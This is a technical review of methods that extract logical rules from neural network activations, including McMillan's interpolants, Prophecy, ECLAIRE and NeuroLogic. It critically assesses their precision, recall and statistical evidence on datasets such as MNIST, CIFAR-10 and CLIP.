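McMillan trained his digit network on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The network's second layer applies 28 filters of 3 × 3 pixels across the image, and the pooling layer keeps the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block. The network classified 98.2% of the 10,000 test images correctly.

He took the rules from the pooling layer, so each round of the search had 2 × 4,732 = 9,464 candidate conditions. The dataset was the first 20,000 training images, and the settings were $\alpha=0.98$, $\gamma=0.55$ and $\mu=0.9$. For each of the digits 7, 5 and 3, he explained the first ten images that the network classified as that digit. He picked these digits before he saw any results.

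For the sevens, the rules had 3.2 conditions on average, with an average precision of 0.982 and an average recall of 0.123. Rules for the threes typically needed three or four units. McMillan's summary is that three units out of 4,732 are enough to predict the outcome with 98% precision. This is true only for the images that satisfy a given rule, on average about an eighth of the sevens, and the rule makes no prediction for the rest.

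The low recall comes mostly from the settings. Each new condition must keep at least a share $\gamma$ of the class inputs still in the data, and $\gamma$ shrinks by the factor $\mu$ each time, so a rule with $n$ conditions has a recall on the learning data of at least

$$\gamma\cdot\gamma\mu\cdot\gamma\mu^2\cdots\gamma\mu^{n-1}=\gamma^n\mu^{n(n-1)/2}.$$

With three conditions, this is $0.55\times0.495\times0.4455\approx0.12$, almost exactly the reported average of 0.123. The search always tries the tightest threshold allowed, so recall tends to stay near this lower bound. The reported recall is therefore weak evidence of how the network represents sevens. The final rule's recall can also be far below $\gamma$, even though each condition met the minimum when the search added it.

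McMillan varied $\gamma$ and $\mu$ for 1,000 images, 100 of each digit, and measured the resulting rules on the test images. A higher $\gamma$ gave rules with higher recall and more conditions. This makes sense because a looser bound excludes fewer wrong images, so the loop must add more bounds to reach its target.

Precision on the test images also rose slightly with recall, although higher recall usually lowers precision. McMillan attributes this to overfitting when a rule covers few images. The 20,000 images contain roughly 2,000 sevens, so a precise rule with a recall of 0.12 covers about 240 images, while one with a recall of 0.01 covers about 20. A condition with a true precision of 0.9 has about a 12% chance of making no mistakes on 20 images, and the search tries thousands of conditions. On 240 images, that chance is practically zero. So a local rule needs some recall for its precision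 to be believable, even though it does not need high recall to explain its own input.

McMillan found the best balance at about 3.3 conditions and a precision of about 0.98, with the same $\gamma$ and $\mu$ as before. Precision on the test images varied only within a very narrow range, so longer rules mainly increase recall, although he describes the trade-off as one between simplicity and precision. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both close to 1, the result is a new classifier trained on the layer's activations, and it will usually be too long to explain anything.

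The method needs little computation because it only has to sort recorded activations and count. Computing one rule about units and another about pixels took an average of 2.8 seconds per image on an eight-core processor.

### From units back to pixels

A bound on a pooling unit means little to most readers, so McMillan runs the method a second time. For each condition in the unit rule, he looks for a short rule that predicts that the unit satisfies its bound, using only the 4 × 4 patch of pixels that the unit depends on. Joining these rules gives one rule about pixels, with lower bounds on bright pixels and upper bounds on dark ones. He calls the whole chain, from image to pixels to units to output, a sequence interpolant.

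On average, the pixel rules used 12.4 of the 784 pixels. The rules for sevens mostly highlighted the digit's upper-right corner and required a dark region above and to the left of the two strokes. The rules for fives highlighted the top horizontal stroke, and those for threes highlighted the three horizontal segments. McMillan invites readers to try drawing a realistic version of another digit that passes through the bright points and avoids the dark ones.

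Restricting each search to one patch shortens the rules and also keeps out pixels elsewhere in the image that merely correlate with the unit, since the patch contains all and only the pixels that can affect it. The step from units to output has no such safeguard, because the fully connected layer receives all 4,732 pooling units and the search may choose any of them, however small its weight.

The chain has a more basic problem. A unit rule with three conditions needs three pixel rules, one for each condition, and all four rules have a precision of about 0.98. If their errors were independent, the pixels would predict the output with a precision of about $0.98^4\approx0.92$. On held-out images, the pixel rules had a precision of 0.996 where McMillan could measure it, higher than that of the unit rules they were supposed to explain.

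He suggests that, because pixels correlate, the pixel rule implies tighter bounds at the pooling layer than the unit rule contains. This is plausible, but it would mean that the pixel rule's success does not depend only on the conditions in the middle of the chain. All the information the network uses about the image passes through the pooling layer, but it can pass through units that the rule doesn't mention. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the sequence is the route from these pixels through these three units to the answer 7.

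McMillan infers from such short and precise rules that the network's representations are highly redundant, and he suggests that interpolants might help to compress it. The inference is reasonable if "redundant" means that a few activations carry much of the information about the output on these images. But about 12 pixels also predict the output, and the redundancy among pixels comes from the images. Much of the redundancy found with the unit rules could come from the images too.

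These rules also do not show that the network could work without the other units. A rule that uses three units covers about an eighth of the images of sevens, and rules for other images can use different units.

### The tool nnitp

McMillan also released nnitp, a program that computes these rules for image classifiers. According to its user guide, the user sets $\alpha$, $\gamma$, $\mu$ and the sample size, selects some layers, and clicks on an image. The program then computes a rule at the last selected layer before the output. Clicking on one of the rule's conditions produces a rule for that condition at the next selected layer back. The program also shows the image region that each condition depends on, and other images that do or do not satisfy the condition.

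nnitp's *Quick start* works through a mistake by a network with six convolutional layers, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The network classifies a picture of a cat as an airplane. The program returns five conditions on units in layer 14:

| Images | Satisfy the rule | Of these, classified as airplane | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 67 | 66 | 0.985 | 0.034 |
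| Test | 39 | 34 | 0.872 | 0.035 |

The search optimized precision on the training images, so the guide rightly tells users to rely on precision on the test images instead.

Three of the five conditions correspond to mostly empty parts of the picture. The other two correspond to regions with a diagonal edge in the real airplane images. A rule at layer 6 predicts one of these two conditions with 98% precision, and the images that satisfy it show a diagonal with some blank space around it. In the cat picture, the diagonal runs between the nose and the left eye. The guide concludes that the network has in effect mistaken the cat's face for a plane's tail or wing, and has learned to treat a diagonal surrounded by blank space as sufficient for "airplane". It suggests adding training images of airplanes against more varied backgrounds.

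This is a good hypothesis about the mistake, but the rule does not establish it. The model gave a different answer for five test images that satisfied all five conditions, so the conditions are not sufficient. A person inferred the diagonal by looking at example images, and according to the guide, examples for a single unit are very hard to generalise about. Nobody tested whether erasing the diagonal from the cat picture changed the answer.

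According to Microsoft's page for the program, it supports only convolutional image classifiers built with Keras, and active development moved to McMillan's own repository in September 2020. No other researchers appear to have used or tested Bayesian interpolants or nnitp in a later study, so the published evidence for the method is still McMillan's own, from small image networks.

### Exact interpolants for one prediction

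Later work has taken up the logical idea more than the statistical one. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) computes true Craig interpolants for single predictions. It cites McMillan's 2003 work on interpolants in verification, but not his 2020 paper.

The method starts with a formula that fixes every input feature to its value in $x_0$. This formula cannot hold together with an encoding of the network and the claim that the output is not $y$. A solver, a program that checks whether constraints can all hold at once, proves this contradiction. An interpolation algorithm then extracts from the proof a weaker condition on the features that still guarantees $y$, and this condition is the rule. The method calls the solver only once, and the rule has a precision of 1 over all possible inputs.

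These rules do not have to be boxes. One of their examples has three features between 0 and 4 and two hidden units,

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_3),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1-x_3),$$

and the network chooses class 1 whenever $h_1\ge4h_2$. If $x_2\le x_1+x_3$, then $h_2$ is zero and the answer must be class 1. This condition relates all three features to one another, which bounds on separate features cannot do.

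A proven rule can still be a poor explanation. On a digit network with one hidden layer of 200 units, one of their algorithms returned rules that relaxed no pixels, so each rule just repeated its image. Three others relaxed every pixel, but their rules contained 209 inequalities on average. The usual methods for shortening the formulas timed out on this network. McMillan's rules need about three conditions, partly because he tolerates some wrong predictions and partly because he can use what the network has already computed.

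Labbaf and colleagues' rules describe inputs because the input features are the only variables that their premise shares with the rest of the formula. If we moved the network's early layers into the premise, the shared variables would be the activations of a hidden layer. The interpolant would then be an exact rule about that layer's units, and it would have to guarantee the output using only the later layers. Labbaf and colleagues leave the analysis of hidden layers to future work.

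The solver normally has to consider both the on and off states of every ReLU unit, which takes a lot of computation in deep networks. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) fix many or all of the units to their states on $x_0$. They add those states to the explanation as conditions so that it remains correct for the original network. Part of the explanation is then an activation pattern. Fixing the units makes the method much faster on deep networks, although the formulas can take up megabytes.

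They also try a version that searches for bounds on the units themselves. The input being explained must satisfy the starting conditions, the conditions at each layer must imply those at the next, and the conditions at the last layer must imply the class. This is close to what McMillan's sequence of rules was meant to be, except that it uses proofs instead of probabilities and doesn't need to assume independence. On two medical datasets with 13 and 15 input features, the search mostly ran out of time unless they fixed the states of the units. On the image datasets, including MNIST, it always ran out of time.

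## Learning rules for a whole class or a whole network

Unlike a local rule, a set of global rules has to cover nearly every input in the class or classes it describes. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) studies how hard it is to check whether such a set is consistent, meaning that no input satisfies rules with conflicting outputs, and whether it is exhaustive, meaning that every input satisfies at least one rule.

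Requiring rules to cover the whole class improves faithfulness only slightly. In the three-unit network, where the score is $a-0.5$, unit $c$ stays at zero until $x_1$ exceeds 0.6, so no threshold on $c$ can raise recall above 0.8 without losing precision. The condition "$a$ above 0.5" has perfect precision and recall, so a learner that optimizes both would not use $c$. It could still use $b$ instead of $a$, because the two are equal on all the data.

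### Prophecy and its decision trees

Prophecy, the tool that Gopinath and colleagues developed, learns all its rules for a layer at once:

1. Run the network on a dataset and record one layer's activations, as values or as on/off states.
2. Label each input with the property to explain, such as the class the network predicts.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the label from the activations.
4. Turn each path that ends in a pure leaf, where all training inputs have the same label, into a rule.
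5. Measure the precision and recall of each rule on separate data.

A decision tree is a branching series of tests, each comparing one unit's activation with a threshold. The learner picks the test that best separates the labels of the inputs that reach it. A path through the tree is a conjunction of test results, so it is an interval rule. Every input follows exactly one path, so the rules are consistent. Two inputs with the same on/off states can have different labels, though, and they end up in the same impure leaf. Prophecy discards impure leaves, so the rules may not be exhaustive.

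Keeping only pure leaves gives every rule a training precision of 100% by construction, so that figure is no evidence for a rule. The useful numbers are its support, which is the number of training inputs that satisfy it, and its results on new inputs. Here are two rules from the second-to-last layer of the digit network:

| Rule for | Conditions | Support | Training recall | Test precision | Test recall |
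|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digit 2 | 15 on/off states | 917 | 15.66% | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| errors | 7 thresholds | 54 | 50.29% | 80% | 30% |

The rule for 2 requires seven units to be on and eight to be off. Gopinath and colleagues learned it from images that the network correctly classified as a 2, so an image that satisfies the rule but that the network misclassifies as a 2 counts as an error. The rule's precision for the output "2" is therefore at least 94.66%. It covers less than a fifth of the twos, and describing the rest would require other paths.

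A path can also contain conditions that don't help identify its own class. The learner chooses the first tests to separate all the labels, and every path below includes them. If the top test mainly separates 7s from 0s, it still appears in every rule for 2, and a reader could easily mistake it for part of how the network recognises a 2.

The rule for errors has seven thresholds on five units, because the tree tested two of the units twice. The rule's support and training recall imply that the network made only a little over 100 errors on the training images, so a test precision of 80% is far better than chance. But the network isn't given the correct labels, so it cannot compute whether it is wrong. The rule may describe a region where the network's activations are ambiguous, but it does not explain an output.

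It can still be useful as a warning. Prophecy's monitoring mode checks a new input against rules for correct and incorrect classification at several layers, then reports whichever kind the input satisfies more often. For this to work, the rules only need to correlate with errors.

### Rules from a vision-language model

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies an image by choosing the caption that fits it best. CLIP correctly classified 98.12% of 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks. The researchers recorded 263,168 activations per picture from one layer in the 18th block of the image encoder, using 400 of the correctly classified pictures and 97 misclassified ones. Prophecy found its rules in 81 seconds.

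| Rule for | Conditions | Training recall | Test precision | Share of test images with this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 6 | 92.33% | 66.99% | 67.1% |
| incorrect | 3 | 43.75% | 36.36% | 32.9% |

The paper does not include the last column, but it can be calculated from the reported percentages, which fit a test set of 100 correctly classified and 49 misclassified images. The rule for correct answers does no better than assuming the model classifies every image correctly. The rule for errors applies to 11 test images, four of which are misclassified, about as many as random selection would give.

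The test results don't support Gopinath and colleagues' view that these rules show potential for capturing the logic behind CLIP's behaviour. When a tree is trained on only 348 images and can split on any of 263,168 activations, it can easily end up with pure leaves by chance.

A second experiment used four labels, one for each combination of car or truck and correct or incorrect. The rule for correctly classified cars had a test precision of 59%, while 34% of the test images had that label. A rule that only recognised cars would have had a higher precision, 70%, because CLIP classified 50 of the 71 cars in the test set correctly. All four rules in the paper start with the same test on unit 396, with cars on one side and trucks on the other. The rules seem to distinguish cars from trucks but reveal little about why CLIP classified an image correctly or incorrectly.

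### From reading weights to fitting trees

Rule extraction is older than deep learning, and researchers usually divide it into three families. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its inputs and outputs, decompositional methods use its hidden units, and eclectic methods combine the two. Validity interval analysis, a method from the 1990s and an ancestor of today's interval rules, already worked with intervals on activations, although later authors class it as pedagogical.

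*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) traces decompositional methods back to the KT algorithm of 1991. KT sorted a unit's inputs by the sign of their weights and searched for combinations that determined the output. For networks with several layers, it produced rules for each layer and then rewrote them to remove the hidden units.

The M-of-N method of 1993 used rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold", which suit units that add up their inputs. Suppose a unit switches on when at least three of its five on/off inputs are on. One M-of-N rule describes this unit, but it would take ten rules that only join conditions with "and", one for each set of three inputs.

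These methods searched the network's weights, so their rules were tied to its connections, but the search grew too quickly for large networks. CRED (2001) used decision trees instead, and DeepRED (2016) extended the idea to networks with many layers. The trees made larger networks manageable, but like McMillan's search, they learn from recorded activations, so they can pick units that the network doesn't use.

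### ECLAIRE and the cost of substitution

DeepRED and REM-D, an optimised version of it, work backwards from the output. They fit a decision tree that predicts the class from the activations in the last hidden layer, then replace every condition in the resulting rules with new rules about the layer before. They repeat this until the rules refer only to input features.

The number of rules can grow quickly. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and each condition can be replaced by any of three rules that have three conditions each. The original rule then becomes $3^3=27$ rules with up to nine conditions each. Repeating this for another layer turns each of those into up to $3^9$ rules, for a total of up to 531,441.

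*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids this with a method called ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer separately, ECLAIRE fits a decision tree that predicts the network's output from that layer's activations. For each rule in the tree, it then marks which training inputs satisfy all the rule's conditions and fits a second tree that predicts this from the input features. The final set pools the rules from all the layers. A new input gets the class that most of its matching rules predict, or a default class if none match.

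Each substitution can add errors. Let $R$ be the conditions on the hidden units, $I$ an input rule that replaces them, and $Y$ the predicted output. Then

$$P(Y\mid I)\ \ge\ P(R\mid I)-\big(1-P(Y\mid R)\big)\frac{P(R)}{P(I)}.$$

The last fraction is important because it usually takes several input rules to replace one hidden rule. If both precisions are 0.98 and $I$ is a quarter as common as $R$, the guarantee is only $0.98-0.02\times4=0.90$. This is the worst case, in which all the hidden rule's mistakes fall inside $I$.

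REM-D makes many more substitutions than ECLAIRE, which makes one per hidden rule, however deep the layer. If each substitution is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, replacing three conditions leaves about 86% of cases without an error. Then replacing the nine conditions that result lowers this to about 54%.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks. XOR is synthetic, MB-ER and MB-HIST concern breast cancer, MAGIC and MiniBooNE come from particle physics, and Letters has 26 classes. PedC5.0 is a pedagogical method that fits one tree to predict the network's predictions from its inputs, without using the hidden layers. Each cell below gives the results for PedC5.0, REM-D and ECLAIRE, in that order.

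| Task | Accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) | Rules | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 52.6 / 88.4 / 91.8 | 53.0 / 88.2 / 91.4 | 1 / 3,337 / 87 | 0.2 / 116 / 4 |
| MB-ER | 92.7 / 91.9 / 94.1 | 93.0 / 92.3 / 94.7 | 22 / 1,573 / 48 | 21 / 155 / 61 |
| MB-HIST | 87.9 / 89.4 / 88.9 | 89.3 / 89.4 / 89.4 | 13 / 71 / 30 | 17 / 129 / 54 |
| MAGIC | 82.8 / 78.6 / 84.6 | 85.4 / 81.1 / 87.4 | 58 / 3,617 / 396 | 3 / 356 / 58 |
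| MiniBooNE | 91.5 / 85.2 / 91.4 | 94.1 / 87.3 / 94.6 | 151 / 1,183 / 1,485 | 87 / 2,981 / 2,931 |
| Letters | 60.8 / 4.2 / 55.7 | 60.3 / 4.0 / 55.7 | 468 / 13,144 / 1,219 | 5 / 1,577 / 473 |

ECLAIRE is clearly better than REM-D overall, and DeepRED's results were close to REM-D's. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of compounding errors, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had to prune REM-D's trees heavily to make it finish within six hours. On Letters, a tree could split a group only if it contained at least 30% of the dataset, while an average letter makes up about 4%. This alone could explain why REM-D did barely better than guessing.

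PedC5.0, which doesn't look inside the network, came within about two points of ECLAIRE's fidelity on four of the six tasks, usually with far fewer rules, and on Letters it did better. ECLAIRE's fidelity also held up well when it used only some of the hidden layers. Since most of this fidelity is available without looking inside the network, it can't be evidence that the rules reflect what happens there. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' case for using the hidden layers is partly about prediction, since they treat the layers as extra versions of the same dataset that reduce overfitting.

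The exception is XOR, a task with ten input features between 0 and 1, where the label depends on whether exactly one of the first two features rounds to 1. Neither feature is informative alone, so PedC5.0 found no useful first split and returned an empty rule. ECLAIRE could use the hidden layers, which had already combined the two features. Its rules rarely include the other eight features, while REM-D's often do. Four rules are enough to describe the task completely, but ECLAIRE produced 87 on average.

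None of ECLAIRE's final rules mention a hidden unit. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, keep the hidden units instead. Their system produces a logic program in which every condition on a hidden unit has its own rules about the layer before, so a reader can follow a prediction through the layers. Their running example is a network for XOR on two binary inputs, with two units in its last hidden layer:

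| Correct output | Unit 0 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.441 | 0.606 |
| 1 | −0.231 | −0.626 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.977 |
| 0 | −0.372 | 0.690 |

The tree learner returns a rule with a single threshold: the output is 0 if unit 0 is at most −0.372, and 1 otherwise. This rule is right on all four possible inputs. But the network's output depends on both units, through the weighted sum $w_0h_0+w_1h_1$ plus a constant. Training pushes the network to give the same output for both rows labelled 0. If the two outputs are exactly equal, $w_1$ must be about $-0.82\,w_0$, and unit 1 supplies more than four-fifths of the change in the sum between the first two rows.

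The actual weights may differ, but the rule quite likely omits the unit that matters most for one of the four inputs. Trieu and Son suggest using the extracted program to guide which hidden units to remove, but that would be risky here.

### NeuroLogic

NeuroLogic, the method of Geng and colleagues, skips layer-by-layer rewriting and builds its rules at one chosen layer. For each unit $j$ and class $c$, it searches for the threshold $t$ with the highest "purity":

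$$\text{Purity}(t)=P(h_j\ge t\mid c)+P(h_j<t\mid \text{not } c).$$

Purity ranges from 1 for a useless unit to 2 for a perfect one. NeuroLogic keeps the $k$ units with the highest purity for each class and turns each into a predicate, which is true when the unit reaches its threshold. It then records which predicates are true on each example of the class. Each distinct pattern becomes a conjunction, and the class rule holds when at least one of these conjunctions is true. A decision tree then compresses the rule.

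High purity can come with low precision, which is why the rules need several units. Suppose 95% of a class and 5% of all other inputs reach the threshold, which gives a purity of 1.9. With ten equally common classes, the precision is only 0.68, and with a thousand it is about 0.02.

Geng and colleagues compared NeuroLogic with ECLAIRE and CGXPlain, a 2023 method that also substitutes rules layer by layer. Each cell lists the results for ECLAIRE, CGXPlain and NeuroLogic, in that order.

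| Task | Fidelity (%) | Rules | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4 / 92.4 / 90.3 | 87 / 3.6 / 10.8 | 6 / 9 / 1 |
| MB-ER | 94.7 / 94.7 / 92.7 | 48 / 5.9 / 5.8 | 124 / 463 / 6 |
| MB-HIST | 89.4 / 89.1 / 92.0 | 30 / 5.2 / 3.6 | 175 / 285 / 2 |
| MAGIC | 87.4 / 91.5 / 90.8 | 392 / 7.4 / 6.0 | 240 / 45 / 17 |

NeuroLogic is much faster, at similar fidelity. Its rule counts are also low, but the rules' conditions are on hidden units, and expressing those conditions in terms of the input takes further rules. The paper's claim of much shorter rules is unreliable, because it lists 263 conditions as the average length of ECLAIRE's rules on XOR, when 263 is the total for all 87 rules.

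An earlier version of NeuroLogic first found units that were active for only one class, then selected the units in the previous layer that contributed most to them, measured as weight times activation. This gives at least some reason to think the network uses the selected units. The current version ranks units by purity alone, which gives no such reason.

The earlier version was also tested on image classifiers, not only on small tables of data. On a digit network with four layers of 256 units, it used about 18 units per class and reached a test accuracy of 89.38%, compared with the network's 97.64%. On ResNet-50, which has 1,000 classes, it used 15 units per class and reached 71.27%, compared with the network's 76.13%.

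These rule sets are too large for anyone to read in full. The digit network needed an average of 1,636.5 conjunctions per class, or about one for every four training images. ResNet-50 needed 236 per class, for a total of 236,000. The rules generalise reasonably well, so they do more than list the training images.

The last step is to ground the predicates, which means relating them to something recognisable in the input. For tabular data, NeuroLogic can fit a tree that predicts each predicate from the input features. For text, it masks a keyword and checks whether the predicate switches off. The earlier version did the same with image regions. Masking provides causal evidence that the input affects the unit, but doesn't test whether the unit affects the output.

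Grounding can also make a rule look simpler than it is. One of the ResNet-50 rules becomes "nose and ears and legs, so English Springer". Geng and colleagues report that it describes all 892 examples of that breed, which is a recall figure. Read literally, the rule would also apply to every other breed of dog. The units may well respond to something specific to springers that the labels don't capture.

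### Rules between layers

*What's in the Box?* (Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken, 2021) describes how layers relate to one another instead of reproducing the output. Its method, ExplaiNN, records whether each unit is on or off and looks for rules $X\to Y$, where $X$ and $Y$ are sets of units in different layers. A rule means that the units in $Y$ are usually on when those in $X$ are, and it can still hold when some units on either side are off.

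Most rule miners would return millions of such rules. ExplaiNN searches for the set of rules $M$ that compresses the recorded activations $D$ best, by minimising

$$L(M)+L(D\mid M),$$

where $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the rules and $L(D\mid M)$ the number needed to write down the activations with their help. A rule stays only if it saves more bits than it costs. An exact search is infeasible, so ExplaiNN builds the set greedily, and it ended up with between a few hundred and 3,000 rules per run.

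Fischer and colleagues start at the output and work backwards, so $X$ is a set of classes in the first round. One rule links seven dog breeds with five units in the last hidden layer of VGG-S, an image classifier. Visualising these units together shows the breeds' characteristic face, but visualising them individually shows little.

The rule "if the image shows a pug, these units are on" describes how often pugs activate the units. That frequency is the recall of the reverse rule, "if these units are on, the image shows a pug", and it can be high even if the units are not enough to identify a pug. Similarly, rules chained through several layers may link units that are active together without one affecting the other.

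But Fischer and colleagues did test whether the units in their rules affect the output. For each class, they zeroed the weights connecting the units in its rules to its score, and compared this with zeroing the same number of random weights into that score. Accuracy fell much further when they zeroed the weights from the rules' units, in most cases to zero.

This is stronger evidence than fidelity because it comes from changing the network. But the random baseline is rather weak, since many randomly chosen units will be off for the class, and zeroing their weights changes nothing. A fairer comparison would use other units that are equally active on the class.

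### When the rules become a second model

With enough rules, a learner can imitate almost any classifier. A large number of rules is one warning sign, but a small set can have the same problem.

A clearer sign that a rule set is a second model, rather than an explanation of the network, is that it predicts well although its individual rules don't. Three rules with a precision of 0.7 and independent errors give the right answer by majority vote 78% of the time on inputs that satisfy all three. Voting improves the prediction, but it doesn't make any of the rules a better explanation. ECLAIRE combines its rules by voting, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues themselves describe it as an ensemble of classifiers. The newer version of Prophecy's monitor can skip the rules and run the decision tree directly, which cuts the running time by about 70% on average but leaves only a second model that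 predicts the network's behavior.

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from networks that classify the nodes of a graph. It attributes any disagreement between the rules and the network to the conditions available and the limits on tree size. Agreement can also have more than one cause, because a rule set can agree with an accurate network simply by learning the task.

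On XOR, CGXPlain's rules matched the correct answer 96.7% of the time and the network only 92.4% of the time. They had learned the task better than they had learned the network. A harder test is whether rules reproduce the network's mistakes. In a task with two classes, let $e_N$ and $e_R$ be the error rates of the network and the rules, and $d$ the rate at which they disagree. They disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so the share of inputs on which both are wrong is

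$$s=\frac{e_N+e_R-d}{2}.$$

The network for MAGIC was wrong on 13.7% of inputs. For ECLAIRE, $s$ is 8.25%, so its rules repeat about 60% of the network's mistakes. For PedC5.0, which never uses the hidden layers, $s$ is 8.15%, so by this measure too, ECLAIRE's access to the hidden layers made almost no difference. Some of the shared mistakes probably come from inputs that would mislead any classifier.

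A set of rules remains an explanation as long as each rule is a claim about the network that could be false. Prophecy's rule for the digit 2 is a claim about 15 particular units, which someone could test by changing those units. An ECLAIRE rule is not a claim about any unit, and the other rules can outvote it if its prediction is wrong.

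## Measuring how well a rule holds on new inputs

A fair test of a rule needs inputs that played no part in learning it:

1. Set the test inputs aside before learning anything. Do not use them to train the network, learn the rule or choose settings such as McMillan's $\gamma$.
2. Fix the rule, including every bound.
3. Run the network on the test inputs and record its outputs and the activations that the rule mentions. Leave out the input being explained, which satisfies the rule by construction.
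4. Count the $n$ inputs that satisfy the rule and the $k$ of these on which the network gives a different output. The measured precision is $1-k/n$.
5. Report $n$, $k$, the recall, and the share of all test inputs that get the stated output.

That share is the precision we would expect from a rule that matched inputs at random, so a rule's precision means little without it. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) used Prophecy's rules to predict whether an image classifier was right about photographs from CIFAR-10. It scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. Prophecy scored 0.06, or 0.497 when it learned from equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Because the network is usually right in a case like this, a rule for "the network is right" can have high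 precision and still be useless.

The first step is easy to violate by accident. McMillan chose $\gamma$ and $\mu$ partly from plots of precision and recall on the test images, so those images influenced the settings. The effect is probably tiny, since precision hardly varied across the plots.

### Rules that match few inputs

Suppose that a rule matches $n$ test inputs and makes no errors. If its true error rate is $p$, a clean record like this has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

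$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Matched inputs, no errors | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 41 | 7.0% |
| 126 | 2.4% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A unit rule with McMillan's average recall of 0.123 would match about 126 of the 1,028 sevens in the MNIST test set. Even with no errors, that isn't quite enough to establish a precision of 0.98, which takes 149 matches. Errors increase the uncertainty. The nnitp rule for "airplane" was wrong on 5 of the 39 test images it matched, so its true error rate could be as high as 25%.

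McMillan's pixel rules are the extreme case. He learned them for 1,000 images and tested them on 40,000 others. Their average recall was 0.005, and 51% of them matched none of the test images. The other 49% had an average precision of 0.996, and precision was the same when all the predictions were pooled.

The 40,000 images include about 4,000 of each digit, so a recall of 0.005 is about 20 matches per rule. If the average includes the rules that matched nothing, the others had about 41 matches each. In that case, the pooled precision is based on roughly 20,000 matches, although one image can match many rules. This is good evidence about the rules as a group, but someone who wants to understand one prediction has only one rule, and the evidence for a single rule is much weaker. A rule that is correct on all 41 images it matches could still have an error rate of 7%.

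We have no evidence about the precision of the 51% of rules without matches. We can only say that inputs satisfying such a rule are rare, probably fewer than 1 in 13,000. Establishing a precision of 0.98 for a pixel rule of average recall would take about 300,000 images, more than four times as many as MNIST contains.

The 40,000 images were new to the rules but not to the network, which had trained on them. This may help explain McMillan's puzzling result that the pixel rules predict the output better than the unit rules they are meant to explain. He measured the unit rules' precision, about 0.98, on the test images, which the network had never seen. Networks usually make fewer mistakes on their training images, so the pixel rules probably had an easier test. McMillan's explanation is that each pixel rule joins several weak predictors learned on separate patches, which raises precision much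 as combining trees does in a random forest. Both explanations could be right, and testing both kinds of rule on the same images would help to separate their effects.

### The best of many candidates

The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is that one of them looks good by luck. The rules that Prophecy found for CLIP's mistakes show how strong this effect can be. It learned them from 348 images, 48 of them misclassified, with 263,168 activations to choose from. Suppose that every one of those activations was pure noise. For a given unit, the chance that the six images with the highest activations are all misclassified is

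$$\frac{48\cdot47\cdot46\cdot45\cdot44\cdot43}{348\cdot347\cdot346\cdot345\cdot344\cdot343}\approx5.2\times10^{-6}.$$

A threshold can also select the six lowest activations, which brings the total to 526,336 chances. In pure noise, an average of 2.7 of these single thresholds would pick out six mistakes and no correct answers, and a tree can then add more conditions. This makes it less surprising that the real rule for mistakes had a precision of 100% in training and 36% on test images.

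A fresh test set corrects for this because luck on the training images doesn't carry over. Once the rule is fixed, the number of candidates it beat no longer matters, and the simple bound above applies. But if someone tests 1,000 rules on the same fresh images and reports the best one, the simple bound no longer applies, because that rule may have come out best by luck on those images. A standard correction is to divide the 5% by the number of rules tested. With no errors in 126 matches, this raises the upper bound on the error rate from 2.4% to 7.6%. It is better to choose the rule on a separate set of images and use the test set only for that rule.

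Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, chose their rules before testing them. They replicated a variant of Prophecy whose rules predict whether an image has a labelled feature, and for each feature they took the rule with the highest recall on the training data. They used MNIST and a set of lymphoma images, and compared their results with those Gopinath and colleagues published for an aircraft taxiing network (TaxiNet) and an object detector (YOLOv4-Tiny). Every rule had a training precision of 100%.

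| Dataset | Rules | Average test precision | Lowest test precision | Average test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14 | 99.63% | 98.66% | 60.30% |
| Lymphoma | 6 | 99.37% | 99.06% | 46.08% |
| TaxiNet | 12 | 76.65% | 0% | 61.88% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | 8 | 74.25% | 69% | 32.13% |

The TaxiNet rule with a test precision of 0% matched only five training images. Another TaxiNet rule had a test precision of 13.5%. The amount of data explains some of the gap between datasets, since TaxiNet had 450 images and each MNIST digit has about 6,000 in the training set alone.

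But the tasks also differ. Digits and lymphoma types are classes that their networks output, while skid marks on a runway or a parked vehicle are not obviously part of what the other two networks output. On MNIST, six of the ten single-digit rules start with a lower bound on the last-layer unit for the same digit, and that unit is almost certainly the digit's class score.

The lymphoma result probably overstates how well the rules hold on new inputs. The researchers cut 374 images into 514,624 overlapping patches and kept only those that an existing network classified with a score above 95%. This removed 14% of the patches, most likely the ones on which a rule would fail. Patches from the same image also resemble one another, so they provide far less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated patches would.

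### Predicting the label instead of the output

A rule can agree with an accurate network just by tracking the true class. A person who had never seen McMillan's network could agree with it about 98% of the time by reading the digits. McMillan's unit rules have roughly the same precision, so their precision is not evidence that they describe the network rather than the digits.

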